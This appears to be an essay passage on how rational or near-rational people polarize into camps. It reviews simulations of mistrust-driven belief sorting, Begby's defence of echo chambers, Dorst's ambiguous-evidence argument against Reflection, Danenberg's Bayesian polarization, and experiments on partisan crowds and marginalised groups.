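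Suppose two people hold identical opinions about genetically modified crops but are certain of opposite answers about vaccines. The distance between their beliefs is 1. If *m* is also 1, each will ignore the other's evidence about crops, even though they agree on that subject. Each will learn about crops only from people closer to them on vaccines, so any difference between the two groups' early results can become permanent.

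In one set of simulations, half of the agents started certain of one answer to the first question and half started certain of the other. When opinions on the second question polarized, they lined up with opinions on the first more closely than they would have if mistrust on each question had depended only on disagreement about that question. This also happened when agents began with random credences on both questions, and when there were three questions, though less dramatically. Each result is an average over 1,024 runs. With very strong mistrust, the agents often split into four camps, one for each combination of answers. This lowered the correlation between opinions on the two questions, but every agent still belonged to a faction.

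The first question could just as well represent a fixed party label. The simulations then show how two parties could come to hold opposite beliefs about a new subject unrelated to what either party stands for. Which party ends up with the true belief varies by chance from run to run, so a partisan in such a society would have no good answer to Joshi's question about how her side could be right about everything.

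Fredrik Jansson and the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi reached a similar result in a 2026 paper, which Stockholm University's *Polarization* describes. Someone who filters by content, in their terms, rejects claims that don't fit what she already believes, while someone who filters by source judges a claim by who makes it. In their mathematical model, agents meet and exchange ideas. When the agents filter by source, two large groups with opposed sets of opinions often emerge, even if the issues start out independent. An agent's view on one issue is then a good guide to its views on the others.

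Jansson and Hattiangadi compare source filtering to the way many digital platforms recommend material. Early systems recommended articles by topic, but later ones suggest whatever people with similar habits have liked. If a platform shows a reader articles about vaccines from people who share her taste in tax policy, it is filtering sources for her the way agents in the model do for themselves.

The result depends on how people combine their agreements and disagreements. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that if agents judged one another by the question they most agreed on, adding more questions could only bring them together. People who meet through a church, a job or a child's school may do something like this, because they know one another as decent neighbours before they learn how they vote.

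### Whether more contact or better information helps

In both of O'Connor and Weatherall's models, everybody hears from everybody else, so lack of contact can't be the cause of the split, but real networks add a further problem. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated agents who want only accuracy and judge sources partly by how well their reports fit what the agents already believe. They found that judging sources this way and the network each caused polarization and made the other's effect worse, and that the harm grew with the size of the network.

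If people actively dislike the other side, more contact with it can itself cause division. In the model of *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, people are drawn towards the choices of their own party and away from those of the other. If the parties are about equal in size and the attraction is twice as strong as the aversion, everyone settles on the same choice when they see both parties equally often. But if more than two thirds of the people they see belong to the other party, the aversion outweighs the attraction and they can split along party lines. A news feed that shows a Democrat mostly outrageous Republicans could have this effect.

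Della Lena, Merlino and Zenou (2026), in *Affective Polarization, Media Outlets, and Opinion Dynamics*, add a media outlet that may be biased. Their agents conform to their own group, reject the other group's views, and listen to the outlet. The economists work out when accurate information or censorship brings average opinion closer to the truth and when it backfires. For example, if Democrats accept an accurate report about crime and Republicans define themselves against whatever Democrats believe, the report can move Republicans further from the truth.

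These two models include the hostility that O'Connor and Weatherall leave out, so they fit bitter political disputes better. But they are weaker accounts of what a reasonable person would do, because an opponent's belief in a claim is seldom evidence that the claim is false.

### Whether an echo chamber can be a reasonable place to be

An echo chamber is a group whose members trust one another and discount outsiders. The philosopher Endre Begby argued in 2022 that a person can end up in one by reasoning well. You need other people to inform you and check your reasoning, but you can't choose them at random, because some are badly informed and some are lying. Like the voter judging the radio host, you can reasonably start to rely on people because they share your well-founded opinions. When they agree with you again, you reasonably become more confident.

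Begby thinks the same reasoning explains why people harden their views after talking to opponents. If people oppose you on guns, abortion and immigration, you may come to think they are less reliable than chance, as Ann did with Beth. Their opposition on a fourth question then seems a small reason to think you are right.

He grants that the result may be bad for democracy. But politics mixes facts with values, and many speakers want to defeat their opponents more than inform them. He argues that in those conditions a circle of trusted allies can protect its members from manipulation, and that one person leaving the circle would not make public debate less hostile.

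Begby's first step is sound, since Elga and Kelly also allow agreement to count as evidence, but the same agreement should not count twice. Suppose a voter picks five confidants out of a hundred acquaintances because they share her view on guns. Their agreement about guns should not make her any more confident, because she would have found five people who agreed with her whether she was right or wrong. Their agreement on a question that played no part in the choice can count, but only if they thought about it for themselves. In a country where people's opinions on different issues are closely correlated, picking friends by their view on guns also largely determines what they will say about abortion, so their agreement on abortion adds little evidence.

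His point about deception has better support. In 1954 the heads of the big American tobacco firms set up a research committee that selectively shared misleading results about smoking. O'Connor and Weatherall discuss a 2015 simulation by Holman and Bruner in which one agent similarly misleads the others by testing only the worse option and reporting inflated results. The honest agents did much better when they could learn to give less weight to a source whose results they found very unlikely. So a community that trusts everybody can do worse than one whose members learn to discount suspicious sources.

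However, some of the honest agents believed the biased source early on. After that, they found its reports plausible and gave little weight to honest ones. An echo chamber preserves whatever its members believed when they stopped trusting outsiders, whether or not it was true. Someone who joined a circle of vaccine sceptics before hearing the evidence is unlikely to be persuaded by it, and rejecting it feels to them the same as rejecting lies.

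O'Connor and Weatherall suggest the harder but safer rule of doubting sources whose results persistently differ from those of most other sources. The tobacco committee would have failed this test, and nobody would have needed to ask whether its members shared their values. For the Lyme dispute, they suggest that a body such as the National Science Foundation bring together independent researchers to review the evidence, since each camp might listen to people whose opinions are closer to its own than the other camp's are.

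### When individual and collective rationality part

In philosophy of science, the Independence Thesis is the idea that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. O'Connor and Weatherall think their simulations fit this thesis. They claim only that discounting colleagues whose beliefs are far from one's own is justifiable, not that it is fully rational. Scientists have to ignore quacks, and a colleague's past conclusions are some evidence of how good a scientist she is.

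But the individual and the group have the same goal in this model. The sceptic who starts at 0.2 would reach 0.87 if she trusted the two reports, even if nobody else changed their habits. Her mistrust harms her own patients first, and it harms the others too because she never tests the new treatment and so has no results to share. But she could not know that all her colleagues were honest, and if she had good reason to suspect some of them, caution may have been her best policy.

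Begby is right that one open-minded person can't repair public debate, but she can still gain a great deal from being open-minded if the people who disagree with her are honest. His defence therefore also needs the claim that much of what opponents say is deceptive, not just mistaken. That will be true of some topics and speakers and false of others.

The interests of current patients can conflict with the need to keep testing an unpopular idea. Suppose a new treatment is better than the old one, but early results happen to make it look worse. Given those results, each doctor does best for her current patients by going back to the old treatment, but if every doctor does so, nobody discovers the mistake. A stubborn doctor who continues with the new treatment may seem unfair to her patients, but she produces the evidence that corrects everyone else. The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued that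 a scientific community benefits from such variety as long as it is temporary.

Weatherall and O'Connor found that the share of true beliefs rose slightly when they increased *m*, the level of mistrust, from 0 to about 0.7, the highest value at which every agent still has some influence on every other. Groups took longer to agree, so fewer settled too quickly on a false belief. Above that value, true beliefs became less common. A group can therefore benefit from members who are slow to be convinced, as long as they can still be convinced.

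### Whether people who sort into camps could be good Bayesians

Henderson and Gebharter showed that two people who apply Bayes' theorem correctly can come to disagree more if they trust different sources. Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, thinks this leaves out the most puzzling feature of polarization, that people can predict it. In *Rational Polarization*, he recalls leaving for a liberal university while an old friend stayed in a conservative town. Neither had a strong opinion about whether guns make people safer, but both could have predicted which way each of their views would shift.

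On standard Bayesian reasoning, you can't expect your opinion to shift in a particular direction. Under a principle philosophers call Reflection, your present credence has to equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. If you expect that good evidence will convince you next year, you already have a reason to be convinced now. Choosing a university gives you no evidence about guns, so if you can predict that the choice will change your mind about them, you seem to be predicting a bias.

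Many students become more conservative at university, so people may not be able to predict which way their politics will drift. Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that they can predict a change in their opinions without knowing the direction. Nathan has no political opinions yet. He is 50% confident that abortion is wrong, 50% confident that guns increase safety, and sees no connection between the two. So he is 50% confident that the claims match, meaning that both are true or both are false. He knows that most people who take up politics come to accept both or reject both. Suppose he gives himself a 40% chance of becoming at least 70% confident that both are true, and a 40% chance of becoming at least 70% confident that both are false. In either case he will be at least 70% confident that they match. His expected future credence that they match is therefore at least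 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, but his present credence is 50%.

Dorst resists the obvious conclusion that people like Nathan will reason badly, partly because it would apply to his own political beliefs too. He argues that a rational person can violate Reflection when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is rational to be unsure how one should respond to it.

In Dorst's example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make a word. A coin toss has determined whether it can. If she finds a word, she knows that it can. If she doesn't, there may be no word, or she may have almost found one and missed it. Dorst supposes that a completable string gives subtle hints, which should raise her credence that there is a word even though she can't be sure she has noticed any.

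| What happens | Probability | Haley's credence that there is a word, on the standard account | On Dorst's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

On Dorst's account, her credence is never less accurate than on the standard account and is sometimes more accurate, yet she can expect it to rise. He thinks that, in the same way, living among liberals made him better at spotting evidence against guns but not evidence for them, and living among conservatives did the reverse for his friend.

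Dorst tested the word puzzles in a pre-registered experiment. Some participants saw a solvable puzzle whenever a coin landed heads, and the others saw one whenever it landed tails. After four tosses, the first group's average credence in heads was 57.7% and the second group's was 36.3%. Participants in a comparison group, who drew marbles from urns, moved apart much less. Their evidence was sometimes weak, but it was clear how to respond to it. So ambiguity seems to drive people apart in predictable directions, but the experiment can't show whether their responses were rational.

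Defenders of the standard account object that Dorst hasn't said what Haley observes. If she notices a hint, she should treat it as evidence and work out how often strings with such hints contain words. If she notices nothing, she shouldn't raise her credence. Once we specify what she noticed and how likely it was, Reflection holds again. People do fail to keep track of all this, but then their limitations cause the drift.

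A trader could also make money from Haley. Suppose he pays her 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads, then sells it back to her after the puzzle at a price equal to her new credence. On Dorst's figures, he loses 17 cents when there is no word, makes 17 cents when she misses one and makes 50 cents when she finds one. His average profit is about 8 cents a round, whereas on the standard account it would be zero. Dorst proves that Haley will never expect to do worse by acting on her new credence, which is correct for any bet whose terms are fixed in advance. The trader profits because his resale price depends on her new credence. She could protect herself by realising that a price of 67 cents comes up only when there is a word, but then she would be reasoning as the standard account recommends.

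The objection seems right about what a perfect reasoner would do. Dorst's account may still be the better description of thoughtful people with limited attention, who respond to hints they can't identify. But it explains large, confident shifts only if Haley repeats the puzzle many times and forgets the letters after each one. She keeps the opinion but forgets some of the details, as most of us do with the news.

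Dorst also lists O'Connor and Weatherall's agents among those whose way of updating should be expected to make them less accurate. O'Connor and Weatherall anticipate this objection in a footnote, where they argue that one can work backwards from their formula to beliefs about colleagues' honesty that would make Bayes' theorem give the same answer. Both claims can be right, because the agents' mistrust would be consistent but undeserved.

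Economists have meanwhile found that standard Bayesians can polarize on several issues at once. In an example by Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, two people consider which policies are best on the economy and on immigration. Each policy can be liberal or conservative, and they start with these credences:

| Best pair of policies | Liberal-leaning person | Conservative-leaning person |
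|---|---|---|
| Liberal on both | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Liberal on one, conservative on the other (two such pairs) | 1/4 each | 1/4 each |
| Conservative on both | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Now both learn that the best policies are either liberal on both issues or conservative on both. Each person rules out the mixed pairs, and the remaining credences are in a ratio of three to one. The first person's credence that the liberal economic policy is best rises from 5/8 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. The same happens on immigration. The same public evidence, which favoured neither side, has moved them further apart on both issues.

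Danenberg proves that this gap can persist however much evidence of the same kind arrives. With two issues and two options on each, evidence that the issues go together is essentially the only kind that can have this lasting effect. But the two people now agree completely that the mixed pairs are wrong, and no single piece of public evidence could push them apart on every combination of issues.

This is compatible with Dorst's argument, because Danenberg's people can't predict the drift. Before seeing the evidence, each was 50% confident that the issues went together. If they had learned the opposite, both would have moved to 1/2 on each issue and agreed. The liberal-leaning person had an even chance of moving to 3/4 or to 1/2, which averages to 5/8, her starting confidence. Nathan, by contrast, expects to become more confident that the two claims are either both true or both false.

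Danenberg doesn't explain where evidence that the issues go together would come from, but mentions a growing public sense that mixed positions are inconsistent. Voters should be careful with such evidence, because in Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations opinions line up even on unrelated questions. So the fact that people who favour low taxes also favour strict immigration rules is poor evidence that the two policies are either both right or both wrong. A voter who treats it as good evidence will polarize by reasoning validly from a mistaken premise.

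### Like-minded crowds that become more accurate

Comparing answers with allies can reduce a group's errors rather than entrench them. In two online experiments in 2019, Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola asked people factual questions that tend to divide the parties, including one about unemployment. Participants then saw the average answer of others in a network made up entirely of their own party and could revise their answers. The groups became more accurate, and the gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank, although no Republican had exchanged answers with a Democrat.

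This can happen when people who are badly wrong are less sure of themselves and so change their answers more. Suppose the right answer is 5 and three Republicans say 5, 8 and 14, an average of 9. If the first keeps that answer and the other two move halfway to the average, the new answers are 5, 8.5 and 11.5, with an average of about 8.3. But if the one who was right moves to 7 and the others don't move, the average rises to about 9.7. So comparing answers helps the group when its best-informed members change theirs the least.

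That condition may often fail outside an experiment. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* cautions that the participants had a motive to be accurate. Their networks also had no party leader at the centre whom everyone could hear but who heard nobody. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that whether influence helps a crowd depends on the combination of how centralised the network is and how the members' first estimates are spread.

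Party labels can undo the benefit of hearing from the other side. *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* (2017) describes an experiment in which networks with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives forecast a climate trend. When participants saw only their network neighbours' average answer, the two groups' forecasts converged, and both reached about 90% accuracy. When the screen also showed the Democratic and Republican logos, people kept to their original views and the groups did not converge. Participants saw answers from the same mix of people with or without the logos, so the logos seem to have been enough to make them discount useful information.

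The crowd experiments don't contradict O'Connor and Weatherall. Becker's Republicans began with different estimates and could learn from one another, whereas the sceptical doctors all used the old treatment, so they could learn nothing about the new one from each other. A like-minded group can correct itself if some members keep checking the facts and the others listen to them, but not if the group treats checking the facts as a sign of disloyalty.

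The philosopher Jingyi Wu used similar simulations to study a society in which a dominant group ignores or discounts a marginalised group's evidence, while the marginalised group listens to everybody. The marginalised group tended to learn the truth more often and sooner, mainly because its members had more evidence. Suppose each group tries a treatment on 100 patients, and the treatment works 55% of the time. The dominant group sees only its own results, and has about an 82% chance of seeing more than half of the patients recover. The marginalised group sees all 200 results, which raises that chance to about 91%.

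Lepoutre argued that members of a disadvantaged group know things from experience that others miss. Wu's result gives a different reason to take their opinions seriously, which would hold even if both groups had the same experiences. The marginalised group does better because it listens to the dominant group as well as its own members, while the dominant group ignores it. It would lose this advantage if it began to ignore the dominant group in return, so the result doesn't support trusting one's own side more.
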